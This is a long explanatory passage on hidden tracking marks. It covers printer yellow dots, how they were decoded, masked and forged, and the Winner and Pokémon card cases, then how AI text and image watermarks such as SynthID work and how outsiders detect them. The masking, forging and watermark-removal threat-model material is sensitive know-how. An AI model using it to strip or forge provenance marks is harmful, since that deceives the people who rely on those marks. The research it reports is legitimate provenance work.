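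EFF also warned against relying on its "no" entries, which meant only that its testers could not see yellow dots. They saw none from Hewlett-Packard's Color LaserJet 8500 series, but suspected some other mark because most Color LaserJets had one. A "yes" could also be wrong, since a badly adjusted printer may produce stray yellow dots. In 2017, after it had stopped updating the list, EFF wrote that all recent commercial colour laser printers, including those listed without visible dots, probably print some kind of tracking code, "not necessarily using yellow dots".

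This warning is an inference based partly on the government papers that hinted at an agreement with all the major manufacturers, and partly on the fact that engineers have invented other ways to mark a page. EFF did not show that any printer used another kind of code, and admitted that it did not know how to test for one. dys2p examined 200 documents, each from a different company, association or public body, and most printed between 2020 and 2023. At least three of the colour documents had no visible dots. Their printers may add no code, or one that blue light does not reveal.

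## How well can the dots be masked, and did that end their use?

EFF's work let anyone read the dots on a DocuColor page, but it gave the printer's owner no way to prevent them. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, adds the dots just before printing, so changing the document can't keep them off the page. Two university groups, one in Illinois and one in Dresden, tried instead to make the dots unreadable by adding more of them.

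### An experiment with four office printers

The 2014 conference paper *Printer Watermark Obfuscation*, by Embar, McHugh and Wesselman, describes three ways to defeat the dots. The most direct was to rewrite the printer's firmware so that it no longer produced them. The researchers did not try this because they had no printers to spare and a mistake would probably have ruined the machine.

Another idea was to hide the dots by printing yellow over the whole page. This looked unprofessional and used a lot of toner. It also failed, because the firmware adjusted to the yellow background and left white gaps that revealed the dots. The manufacturers had evidently planned for yellow backgrounds, though they may have been thinking of ordinary yellow pictures rather than attempts to hide the code.

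The idea that worked was to cover the page with a grid of extra yellow dots. The group made a transparent image of such a grid and set it as the background of a Microsoft Word template, so any document written in the template carried the extra dots. The four printers on their campus differed enough to make this awkward:

| Printer | Grid spacing | Printer's own marks | Marks on a yellow background |
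|---|---|---|---|
| Konica Minolta bizhub C452 | 0.5 mm | Dots, about 0.19 mm wide | White gaps in place of the dots |
| HP LaserJet Pro M251nw | 0.8 mm | Dots, about 0.19 mm wide | Dots with white above and below |
| HP LaserJet Pro M451nw | 0.8 mm | Dots, about 0.19 mm wide | Dots with white above and below |
| HP LaserJet Pro M451dn | 0.8 mm | Dashes, 0.06 by 0.14 mm | Dashes with white above and below |

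A grid that covers HP's dots misses Konica Minolta's, so the group concluded that no single template could work for every printer. Each machine also shifts its whole pattern slightly on the page, so the user has to shift the grid to match.

Embar and colleagues wrote that their grid made the dots useless, but they judged this from magnified images and give no success rate. The only code they explain how to read is Xerox's, and none of their printers was a Xerox, so they did not show that a decoder would fail on a masked page. It is also unclear how the template's dots could be slightly larger than the printer's, as they describe them, when each is a single pixel at 600 dots per inch, or about 0.04 mm. Toner spreads on paper, but they do not report how large the added dots were once printed.

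### Why extra dots destroy the code

Masking cannot take a dot away, but it can fill the empty positions, which carry as much of the code as the dots do. Write *x* = 1 for a position where the printer puts a dot and *x* = 0 for one it leaves empty, and define *m* in the same way for the mask. The page shows a dot, *y* = 1, wherever at least one of the two has put one:

*y = x OR m*

If *m* is 1 everywhere, *y* is 1 everywhere, whatever *x* was. The printer's own dots are all still on the paper, but nobody can tell them from the added ones. In EFF's DocuColor example, the columns that held 21, 43, 65 and 00 would all read 127, as would the same columns on a page from any other DocuColor.

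Masking the dots requires knowing where they can appear, but not what they mean, so Embar and colleagues could attack codes they could not read.

This argument depends on the added dots looking just like the printer's own and sitting exactly on the grid. If they are a different size or slightly out of line, an examiner with a microscope may be able to tell the two sets apart.

A perfect mask hides which machine printed a page, but it still shows that someone wanted to hide this. Masking fills every DocuColor column with eight dots, so every column fails the parity check, which requires an odd number. The spacing of the grid is also still a clue to the manufacturer.

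Random dots mask the code much less well than a full grid does. A reader of ScienceBlogs (2018) suggested adding a random pattern to every document. If the random dots cover half of the empty positions and fall differently on each copy of the code, the chance that they cover a particular empty position in all of ten copies is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. An investigator can therefore recover almost exactly the printer's own pattern by comparing ten copies, far fewer than a single sheet contains, and keeping only the dots that appear in every one.

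### Cleaning a scan and masking a print

The Dresden group built the four layouts from its survey into the program deda. According to The Register, deda identifies the pattern on a page and adds dots at locations the layout allows, making the code meaningless. TU Dresden's German press release, *Geheime Daten auf dem Druckpapier?* (2018), likewise says the program adds dots in the free fields until nobody can recognise or decode the original code word.

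Deda handles scans differently, by erasing the dots from the blank areas of the file. According to the toolkit's *DEDA* page on PyPI, the public library of Python software, this "(mostly)" removes the tracking data. Dots over a pale picture or a grey box remain, and because the code repeats so often, an investigator might be able to piece it together from them. Cleaning a scan also leaves the dots on the paper original, and if someone prints the cleaned file on another colour laser printer, that printer adds its own.

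A simpler way to clean a scan is to convert it to black and white. Sophos News' *Tool scrubs hidden tracking data from printed documents* (2018) reports that Gabor Szathmari, a researcher at CryptoAUSTRALIA, added this function in 2017 to a document-cleaning tool from First Look Media, which owned the news site The Intercept. Every pixel has to become either black or white, because in greyscale a yellow dot can survive as a very faint grey one.

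Masking a print takes more preparation. The user prints and scans a test page, which deda uses to locate the printer's dot pattern and create a mask specific to that printer. Deda then adds the mask to a PDF of the document, which the user prints without margins. The documentation recommends checking the printed page under a microscope. If the added dots do not cover the printer's own, the user can adjust their size and position.

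Deda needs extra software to mask the white or light parts of a picture, and its documentation offers that software only for Unix and Linux. Without it, the printer's dots in those parts stay unmasked. With 150 copies of the code on an A4 sheet, each copy takes up about four square centimetres, so a patch of pale sky in a photograph could contain a complete one. This repetition makes masking harder, because one unmasked copy is enough to read the code.

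Deda may also fail to recognise a pattern, in which case it can extract the dots for further study but has no list of possible positions to fill. The Canon code that dys2p could not decode is a likely example. The version of deda on PyPI is still a pre-release and carries a warning that it may be unstable.

Help Net Security's *Researchers release app that masks printers' tracking dots* reported that the group could delete or mask the patterns completely, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Richter and colleagues write in their abstract only that they "investigated anonymization approaches", and neither the abstract nor the documentation gives the rate at which masked pages defeated a decoder. Filling the grid should work if the mask is well aligned, but it is unknown how often ordinary users manage to align it.

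Masking the dots does not remove other traces that may show an investigator what kind of printer to look for. Sophos News mentions the fine patterns that printers use to mix colours and slight differences in the shapes of printed characters. These are weaker evidence than the dots because, as Richter and colleagues note, such methods usually identify only a printer's model and not the individual machine. The same abstract recommends that forensic examiners combine these methods with the tracking dots, so the group that published the masking tool also saw a legitimate use for the dots.

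### Writing false dots

Deda can also write tracking dots. One command adds dots to a PDF that encode whatever the user chooses, and another copies one printer's dots for use on a different printer. The documentation offers these commands to people who want to hide that their printers add no dots. These functions also make forgery easier, because the program works out the dot pattern for the user.

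A forger still needs a suitable printer. A machine that adds its own dots will print the real code as well as the false one. If both codes use the same grid, the forger, like someone masking the dots, cannot remove those the printer adds. Extra dots can only raise a column's value, so 21 cannot become 20. The practical choice is a colour printer that adds no visible dots of its own, such as one marked "no" on EFF's list.

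The possibility of forgery matters most when the code is the only evidence, because a court then cannot tell whether the printer or a person put it on the page. If the printer's log shows a job at the minute encoded in the dots, forgery is much less likely, because the forger would have needed to know about that job. Nobody appears to have documented a case of false dots being used to frame a printer's owner.

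### What identified Reality Winner

The most famous case involving the dots began in May 2017, when Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), printed a top-secret report on Russian hacking during the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept. According to the court papers, investigators identified her in another way, though many people believe the dots gave her away.

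That account comes from FBI agent Garrick's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2017). The news outlet contacted the agency on 30 May and gave it a copy of the report. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out of a secure building. An audit showed that six people had printed the report. The agency examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had had e-mail contact with the outlet. When Garrick interviewed her at home on 3 June, she admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and posting it.

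emptywheel's *Which Was a More Sensitive Open Secret*, a blog post that also draws on the search warrant papers, adds that Winner had written to The Intercept in March from her work computer, through a private Gmail account, about a podcast. The post points out that the official account never mentions the dots.

On 5 June, after The Intercept had put the scanned report online, Robert Graham explained on his security company's blog, Errata Security (2017), how to find the dots in the published file and enter them into EFF's decoder. The decoded dots gave a printer model number of 54, a serial number of 29535218, and a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Other people got the same result, and so did The Washington Post, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2017). The date matches Garrick's statement that Winner printed the report on or about 9 May.

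As Fortune (2017) also reported, Graham thought the NSA "almost certainly" had a record of who used that printer at that time. If so, the dots could have reduced the list from six people to one. The hour they recorded might have needed correcting, because EFF had warned that a printer's clock can be wrong or set to another time zone. But print records and an e-mail had already led investigators to Winner, and she had confessed two days before Graham published his post.

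Someone at the NSA or the FBI may still have looked at the dots, because Garrick wrote that his statement covered only enough to justify an arrest and left out other things he knew. The emptywheel blogger did not doubt that officials had used the dots to confirm that they had the right person, but offered no evidence. Later accounts dropped the uncertainty. The Register wrote that the technique had "helped to sink" Winner, and TU Dresden stated that the dots had exposed her. Neither gave a source that could outweigh Garrick's sworn statement.

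The case shows how well the dots survive ordinary handling. Strangers could still read the code with a free tool that was nearly twelve years old, even after the pages had been folded, mailed, scanned and put online as a PDF.

### Pokémon cards from the 1990s, printed in 2024

In 2024, hundreds of supposed prototype cards from the mid-1990s development of the Pokémon trading card game came up for auction. Most were believed to come from Takumi Akabane, one of the game's designers. CGC, which authenticates and grades collectible cards, had certified them with his help. Individual cards sold for between $1,000 and more than $200,000, according to Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes* (2025).

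A collector who had bought some of the Pokemon playtest cards examined enlarged images for yellow dots and published the results on a forum in January 2025, in *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024* (pfm, 2025). Many of the cards carried the DocuColor code, with 24 in the year column. The same serial number appeared on multiple cards, including one that Akabane had signed in front of a CGC witness. Nintendo Life (2025) gave the printing date as June 2024.

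The dots did not establish the origin of every card. Some had no dots, including the earliest black-and-white designs, and pfm called the evidence on the best of these inconclusive. The best versions of three other cards seemed to date from 1996. Some cards had a second dot pattern as well as the 2024 code. Scanning a card that already had dots and reprinting it on another machine should produce two patterns, because a good scan picks up the first set and the second printer adds its own.

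The 2024 dates are unlikely to be forged. They ruined the card's value, and anyone adding false dots to make a card look old would have chosen a date from the 1990s. Free software can now write false dates, so a date that helps the seller deserves more suspicion. A 1996 date would be weaker evidence that a card is genuine than a 2024 date is evidence that it is fake.

CGC responded within days. Stern reported in *CGC recalls more than 1,500 Pokémon cards amid forgery investigation* that the company listed 1,561 cards and required their owners to send them back for analysis. The most expensive prototype had sold for $204,000. Stern put total sales at more than $1 million, while pfm thought they probably exceeded $10 million. Later posts in pfm's thread list where buyers could apply for refunds, and one buyer was waiting for CGC's insurer to approve a payment.

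In this case the dots were the evidence that exposed the cards, a role the affidavit in Winner's case does not credit them with. An amateur found the dots in images that were already public. They identified a printer and a date, but not the person who had used the printer.

### Did users or manufacturers change anything?

There seems to be no published count of how many people mask their prints, but the few available figures suggest little interest. The publisher's record for *Printer watermark obfuscation* (2014) showed 11 downloads in the year to March 2025 and one citing paper, the one from Dresden. These figures are weak evidence of actual use, since the authors offered their template separately and people could find deda without reading either paper. Still, there is no sign that masking ever became common, and the work it requires makes that unlikely.

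Manufacturers did not abandon yellow dots after 2005. Embar and colleagues found them on every colour page from their four printers, three of which were recent purchases. The NSA's printer was still using the DocuColor code in 2017, and the printer that produced the Pokémon cards was using it in 2024. Both machines may have been old, so neither case shows that Xerox or anyone else was still building the code into new models. But the code remained in use long after its publication, and nobody has reported an update that replaced it in existing printers.

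Schoen told Quartz in June 2017 that some manufacturers had switched to a "second generation" of tracking technology, according to a passage that a reader quoted under emptywheel's post. He said EFF had never decoded it "or even had a way to detect it". He did not say in that passage which manufacturers he meant or how he knew. If he was right, masking every yellow dot on a page may still leave a working code on it. EFF invited any manufacturer that did not track its printouts to say so publicly and offered to print the statement.

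There is no public evidence that any manufacturer changed its code in response to deda. Moody predicted that they would "come up with new ways of tracking documents". The companies the Dresden researchers contacted would not say why their printers added dots or who had asked for them. Outsiders would have little to notice if a manufacturer switched to an invisible mark, so the lack of evidence does not show that the codes stayed the same.

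The dots remained useful mainly because so few people knew about them, even after EFF had published the code. When a ScienceBlogs writer looked into them in 2017, nearly everything he found was more than ten years old. The blogger behind emptywheel, who writes about surveillance and leaks, had not heard of them before the Winner case. The Intercept, a news site known for publishing secret documents, posted a scan with readable dots. CGC told buyers it had "a very thorough process" for authenticating the prototypes, but it certified cards whose dots encoded a 2024 date in a code that had been public since 2005.

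People who know about the dots can avoid them. The emptywheel post mentions another source who gave The Intercept a printed FBI manual without any tracking dots, though it does not explain how. Anyone who controls both the file and the printer can mask the dots with some patience. Someone who prints from an employer's computer on an employer's printer has fewer options, because deda needs a test print, a scan and a chance to alter the file before printing.

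The dots also have to be masked before the page changes hands. A person who learns about them afterwards can clean any scans they still have, but cannot mask a sheet that someone else already has. The buyers of the Pokémon cards had the sheets, so once one of them learned to read the dots, whoever had printed the cards could no longer hide the date.

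## How do hidden watermarks in AI output work?

A printer can add its dots to any document because white paper leaves room for them. Plain text has much less room for a hidden mark. Some methods insert invisible characters into finished text or swap words for synonyms, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that such edits can leave noticeable traces. Google and Anthropic instead put their text watermarks in the model's choice of words, so the software has to add the mark while the model is writing.

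### Choosing the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary often holds 50,000 or more of them. At each step, the model gives every token a score based on the text so far, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For example, after "The weather today was cold and", "overcast" might get 40%, "grey" 35% and "sugary" almost nothing. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

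A text watermark works by influencing the draw that selects each token. This happens after the model has scored the tokens, so the model needs no retraining. The detector can work without the model because it only has to repeat the calculation that influenced each draw.

The watermark can influence a draw only when more than one token could be picked. Engineers measure the amount of choice as entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities and zero when one token has a probability of 100%.

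### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method simple enough to check by hand. Before choosing each token, the software runs the previous token through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that number to randomly split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the strictest version, it then chooses only green tokens.

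Someone who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about half of the time. Such a person has a one in 65,536 chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row, so even a very short text could reveal the watermark. But the strict rule can block the right word. After "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama", and the model cannot write it if it is on the red list.

The softer version adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token before the software calculates the probabilities. If δ is 2 and two words, one green and one red, would each have had a 50% chance, the bonus raises the green word's chance to 88%. But a red word that started at 99.9% still has more than a 99% chance, so "Obama" can still follow "Barack". The watermark therefore appears mainly where several words would fit about equally well.

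The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. Write *T* for the number of tokens, *g* for the number of green ones and γ for the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The test score is

*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*.

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. In a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary on the green list, chance would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 128, then *z* = 28 / 7.1 ≈ 4.0. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts would score above 4.

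Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, written by a small open model to continue news-like web text. With a bonus of 2, the passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, far above the 128 needed, and the detector found 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages with low entropy. In one, the model had reproduced a person's sports report almost word for word from memory, so the detector was arguably right not to flag it. That text scored −1.13, which means it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

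Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an unmarked article that uses the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each pair of words only once.

In its basic form, this scheme has no key. Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can recreate the lists, and so can run the detector or write text that passes it, as with the DocuColor dots. The private version hashes a secret key together with several of the preceding tokens. Using more tokens makes the lists harder to work out from the model's output, because each combination of tokens has its own lists. It also makes the mark more fragile, because changing one token disrupts the lists for every later token whose hash includes it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three tokens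 in the simple private version.

### SynthID-Text and its tournaments

A green list changes the model's probabilities by giving green words a bonus at every step. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, can leave those probabilities unchanged on average. It belongs to a family of methods that change only the source of the randomness in token selection. According to Anthropic, this family goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

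SynthID-Text combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed. The seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The scores look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recalculate them, because the same key and the same four tokens always give the same scores.

The software then holds a tournament. The simplest version has one round with two candidates, both drawn according to the model's probabilities. The candidate with the higher score becomes the next token. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.

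Suppose the two candidates are "overcast" and "grey". Their scores can be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1, and all four cases are equally likely. The winner scores 0 only in the first case, so it scores 1 three times in four. In unmarked text, a word scores 1 half the time. Over 100 words, watermarked text should total about 75 points and unmarked text about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. An unmarked text would reach 75 points, five standard deviations above its expected total, by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

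The model's probabilities decide which words become candidates in the tournament, and across many seeds "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to win a match between them. For any one seed the preference is fixed, but it changes whenever the preceding words change. Dathathri and colleagues proved that with two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability on average over the seeds. With more than two, the watermark is easier to detect, but this guarantee no longer holds and the text may get worse.

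A match cannot carry any signal if both candidates are the same word. This happens 60% of the time if, for example, the model gives one word a probability of about 72% and another 28%. The winner then has a score of 1 only half of the time in those matches and three quarters of the time in the rest. The average is

*0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60*.

Over 100 words, the marked text now collects 60 points, only two standard deviations above chance. About one unmarked text in 35 would score at least as high. The text would have to be 625 words long to get back to five standard deviations. Short texts are hard to test because they have few draws, and factual texts are hard to test because many of their draws have only one likely outcome.

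The real scheme strengthens the watermark signal in each word by using more rounds, each with its own set of scores. With three rounds, the software starts with eight candidates, pairs them off, and keeps pairing off the winners until one is left. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running that many would require more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the result from the probabilities instead of drawing them all. In one test, this added 0.57% to the time the model took to produce a token. Later rounds contribute less than early ones because the surviving candidates are increasingly often the same word.

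The simplest detector averages all the scores. With *m* rounds and *T* tokens, it computes

*Score = (1 / mT) × Σ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)*,

where *gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)* is the score of token *xₜ* in round *l*, given the seed *rₜ*, and the sum runs over every token and every round. Unmarked text should average about one half and marked text should average more. Dathathri and colleagues also let the detector decline to answer when the result is too close to call, which reduces errors but leaves some texts without a verdict.

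Better models may make detection harder. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy. A more certain model has fewer plausible words to choose from, which leaves less room to embed a watermark.

If the same four tokens come up again in an answer, the software chooses the next token without a watermark. Otherwise it would favor the same words each time, and the text could get stuck in a loop. The software usually clears its record of these combinations when the answer ends, so two answers that share a phrase can also share a preference for what comes next. This slightly reduces the variety among answers. The words SynthID-Text favors keep changing, but its preferences are consistent enough to give an outsider a pattern to look for.

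### The trial in Gemini

Google tested whether users would notice the watermark. It randomly sent some questions from users of its chatbot Gemini to a watermarked version of the model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared the ratings for about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and that of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Google went on to watermark Gemini's text.

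Ratings like these would reveal a watermark that made the writing clumsy, but users may not notice a slightly less accurate answer. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers that Gemma, one of Google's open models, gave to 3,000 questions that needed an explanation. They saw no significant difference in correctness, grammar, relevance, helpfulness or overall quality.

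Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on smaller open models, including Gemma and Mistral, rather than in the trial. The trial's 20 million responses are therefore good evidence about quality but not about how reliably anyone could recognise an answer from Gemini.

### What Anthropic has described

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text with a secret key. Anthropic states that it changes only the source of the randomness. This suggests that each match has two candidates, as in the version of SynthID-Text that preserves the model's probabilities, though Anthropic has not said so.

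*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an outsider's audit of Claude, lists three other details that are not public: how many preceding tokens the seed depends on, whether and how the keys change, and how the software treats repeated phrases. By Kerckhoffs's rule, publishing these settings should do no harm as long as the key stays secret. Keeping them private makes it harder for outsiders to test the watermark or to know what a failed test means.

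Claude's payload does not identify the user, but a provider could still identify customers by giving each one a different key and checking which key fits a text. Anthropic appears to rule this out, because it states that the key holds no information about users either. Outsiders cannot verify this because they have no access to the keys.

The strength of the mark depends on how many words Claude chose. If someone asks Claude to translate their essay, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the mark can be strong even though all the ideas are the person's own. If Claude only corrects the grammar, the mark can exist only in the corrections and may be too weak to detect. Computer code generally carries less of the mark because it often has to be exact, although comments in the code leave more freedom in wording.

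Anthropic also says that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. SynthID-Text can work at any temperature above zero, so this limit probably comes more from how Anthropic added the watermark to those models than from the scheme itself.

### A watermark that a network learns

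A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does, because small changes to its pixels are invisible. Google adds its SynthID-Image watermark after a model has finished the picture. Gowal and colleagues chose this order so that one detector could work for all of Google's image models, including future ones. The drawback is that the watermark always alters the picture slightly.

SynthID-Image uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a picture and returns a nearly identical one with a watermark. The detector, which Gowal and colleagues call the decoder, takes a picture and decides whether it has one. The networks learn by practising on many images. Each time, the encoder marks a picture, the training software alters it at random, perhaps by cropping or compressing it, and the detector has to find the mark. The detector also has to reject unmarked pictures that have gone through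 the same changes. In symbols, training looks for an encoder *f* and a detector *g* that minimise the average of

*ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)*, subject to *d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε*.

Here *x* is the original picture, τ is the random alteration, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The condition on the right limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. A looser limit allows a stronger watermark, but one that people are more likely to see.

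Training produces this mark's pattern, which is stored in millions of numbers, known as weights, inside the two networks. Nobody writes down a layout, as somebody must have done for the DocuColor grid. An outsider would therefore need the detector, or a good imitation of it, to read the mark. The weights serve much the same purpose as the key in a text watermark, but they are harder to replace. Gowal and colleagues point out that they can update the detector at any time, but every later detector must still recognise the old encoder's marks in pictures already in circulation.

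The watermark can also hold a longer payload. SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to other companies, can store 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. A payload can show which company's model produced a picture. This matters more now that the system's users include OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

### What SynthID-Image has to withstand

A threat model lists what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. The one for SynthID-Image covers attackers who want to remove a mark, forge one, change its payload, or steal the networks or their secrets. Some have only black-box access, while others have the networks' weights. Some also have the same picture with and without the mark, which makes an attack much easier. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and mainly aim to make black-box attacks require too many resources to carry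 out on a large scale.

Two precautions protect the mark against outsiders who compare pictures. First, training penalises marks that still work after someone moves them to another image, so each mark depends on the picture it belongs to. This defends against the copy attack, and averaging many pictures should also reveal less than it would with a static mark. Second, the same prompt with the same random starting number should always produce exactly the same marked picture. Otherwise an attacker could generate the picture twice and compare the two versions to find the mark.

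A provider can also check a suspicious picture against a database of fingerprints, which are short numerical summaries of the pictures its models have produced. A forged watermark would then not be enough to make a picture pass as the provider's, because the picture would also have to match a stored fingerprint. However, storing fingerprints costs money, and wrong matches become more common as the database grows, so the provider may have to delete old fingerprints.

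Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of ordinary edits, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. They set the detector so that it wrongly flagged one unmarked picture in a thousand, averaged over the harshest edits. It found 99.98% of the marks when the edits varied randomly in strength and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest setting. The best competing method found 90.62% and 83.37%, respectively.

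| SynthID-O after editing | Marks found | Payload bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% |
| All edits, random strength | 99.98% | 99.59% |
| All edits, harshest strength | 99.72% | 98.07% |
| Several edits combined, harshest strength | 98.06% | 89.46% |

In the last row, the detector still finds almost every mark but misreads more than 10% of the bits, or about 14 out of 136. A company can protect a shorter message against such errors by storing it with some redundancy, as printers do with repeated grids and parity dots.

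These are Google's own results for the version it offers to partners, not the one in its products. They are strong evidence that the watermark survives ordinary handling, but they do not measure how well it resists deliberate removal.

### Signed metadata is not a watermark

Many AI companies also attach a signed label, usually called a Content Credential, to the files their models produce. The label follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and can record which company's software made a picture and how someone edited it later. Camera makers use the same standard for ordinary photographs.

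The company secures the label with a digital signature. It signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture or moves the label to another one, the signature no longer matches. A forger would need the company's private key to make a valid label.

The label is much easier to remove, and even an ordinary upload or download can strip it, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI therefore adds both a C2PA label and a SynthID watermark to its pictures. The label holds more information and is harder to fake, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, it gives no firm result about where the picture came from.

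Anthropic watermarks Claude's text and adds a C2PA label to image files that Claude produces. A file label would not help much with text, because the label is lost when someone copies the text out of the file.

The two methods also differ in what a company can safely share. With C2PA, the public key lets people check labels but not make them. In SynthID-Text, the detector uses the same key as the software that adds the mark, so anyone with the key could also produce text that passes the check. A company that wants outsiders to use its text detector therefore has to run it for them or trust them with the key.

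### Which parts are secret?

All of these AI watermarks can work even when people know about them, and their general methods are public. Google has released code for SynthID-Text, and InfoQ (2026) reports that this includes a version for Hugging Face, a widely used collection of AI software. This openness is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended and very different from the early secrecy around printer dots. SynthID-Image fits his rule less well because its weights are partly scheme and partly key, and replacing them takes more than choosing a new number.

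| System | Is its existence secret? | Is the scheme secret? | Is the key secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox DocuColor dots | No, but few owners knew before 2004 | No, since EFF published it in 2005 | No known key |
| Green lists, basic version | Up to whoever uses it | No | No key |
| Green lists, private version | Up to whoever uses it | No | Yes |
| SynthID-Text in Gemini | No | No, Google has published the method and code | Yes |
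| Claude's text watermark | No | Partly: the method is public, but some settings are not | Yes |
| SynthID-Image | No | Partly: the design is public, but the weights in Google's products are not | Yes, with the weights doing much of a key's work |
| C2PA labels (not a watermark) | No | No, it is an open standard | The signing key is secret, the checking key is public |

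## Can outsiders detect an AI watermark that nobody has announced?

EFF could see tracking dots on a single sheet with a blue torch. A watermark in the choice of words shows up only in the statistics of many answers, because the model could have written any single marked answer without the watermark. The closest equivalent to the blue light is to ask a carefully designed question hundreds or thousands of times, much as EFF printed one page repeatedly on the same machine.

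### Questions that expose a watermark

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents three tests for detecting a watermark from outside. The tests are designed for someone who has only black-box access and cannot change the model's settings or see its probabilities. Each test looks for a side effect of one family of watermarking schemes.

Green-list schemes favour certain words after certain other words. To detect this, the test prompts the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model repeats the sentence and adds a fruit. If the scheme uses only the last few tokens, those are all 3s, so the digit determines whether "peaches" is on the green list and the verb has no effect.

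The researchers used ten verbs and nine digits and collected 100 answers for each combination. They put the results in a grid, with a row for each verb and a column for each digit, and flagged the cells where the model had chosen one particular fruit unusually often or unusually rarely. An unmarked model may choose peaches often, and even more often after "I ate", but it is unlikely to choose them rarely after 3s and often after 7s regardless of the verb. Flags that line up in columns therefore suggest a watermark. To check how easily chance could produce such columns, the program shuffles the cells 10,000 times. The share of shuffled grids that line up at least as well as the real one is roughly the test's p-value, and a small p-value is evidence of a watermark.

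Fixed-sampling schemes take their random numbers from one long secret list and start each answer at a random point in it. The same prompt and the same starting point always give the same answer, so a list of *k* numbers allows at most *k* different answers to any prompt. After *n* requests, the expected number of different answers is

*R(n) = k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)*.

The test asks the model 1,000 times to continue "This is the story of". An unmarked model should write 1,000 different openings. If the watermark uses a list of 256 numbers, the formula gives only about 251 different openings, and with 2,048 numbers it gives about 791.

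Cache-augmented schemes record recent word combinations and leave out the watermark when one recurs. This is meant to preserve the model's probabilities, but it also lets an outsider compare marked and unmarked answers. The test makes the model repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. When the outsider asks again immediately, the string is already on record and the model chooses without the watermark. When the outsider waits until the software has cleared the record, the watermark influences the choice. If the two sets of answers choose the fruits in different proportions, the model probably has a watermark of this kind.

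| Family | What gives it away | Requests | Cost at GPT-4o prices, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | Word preferences that follow the preceding tokens | About 9,000 | Under $3 |
| Fixed-sampling | Repeated answers | 1,000 | About $0.28 |
| Cache-augmented | Different choices once a phrase is on record | 150 | About $0.10 |

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models, to which they added the watermarks themselves. Each test's typical result was significant only when the model carried a mark from the family that test was designed to detect. On one model, the green-list test typically missed the mark in two of eight settings, and on another the cache test detected the subtler schemes only about 60% of the time. Switching a green-list mark off for every second request, or picking one of three keys at random, did not hide it from the test.

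*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, another paper from 2024, describes a different test, which compares a model's answers to similar prompts. The paper also proposes a watermark that is harder to identify this way, though the owner's detector is then less robust.

### What the tests found in commercial models

In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues ran their three tests, each designed to detect one family of watermarks, on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. None of the companies had said that these models carried a watermark, and the tests found no sign of one. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. The results made it unlikely that the models used a watermark from any of the three families, but could not rule out one that works differently.

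After Google published SynthID-Text, the group found that the green-list test also worked on it, because the tokens it favors also depend on the last few tokens. The test easily detected SynthID-Text in Gemma but found nothing in Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's developer interface. That result agreed with Google's statement that the watermark was in the Gemini website and app. The group did not test the website, which would have required collecting answers by hand.

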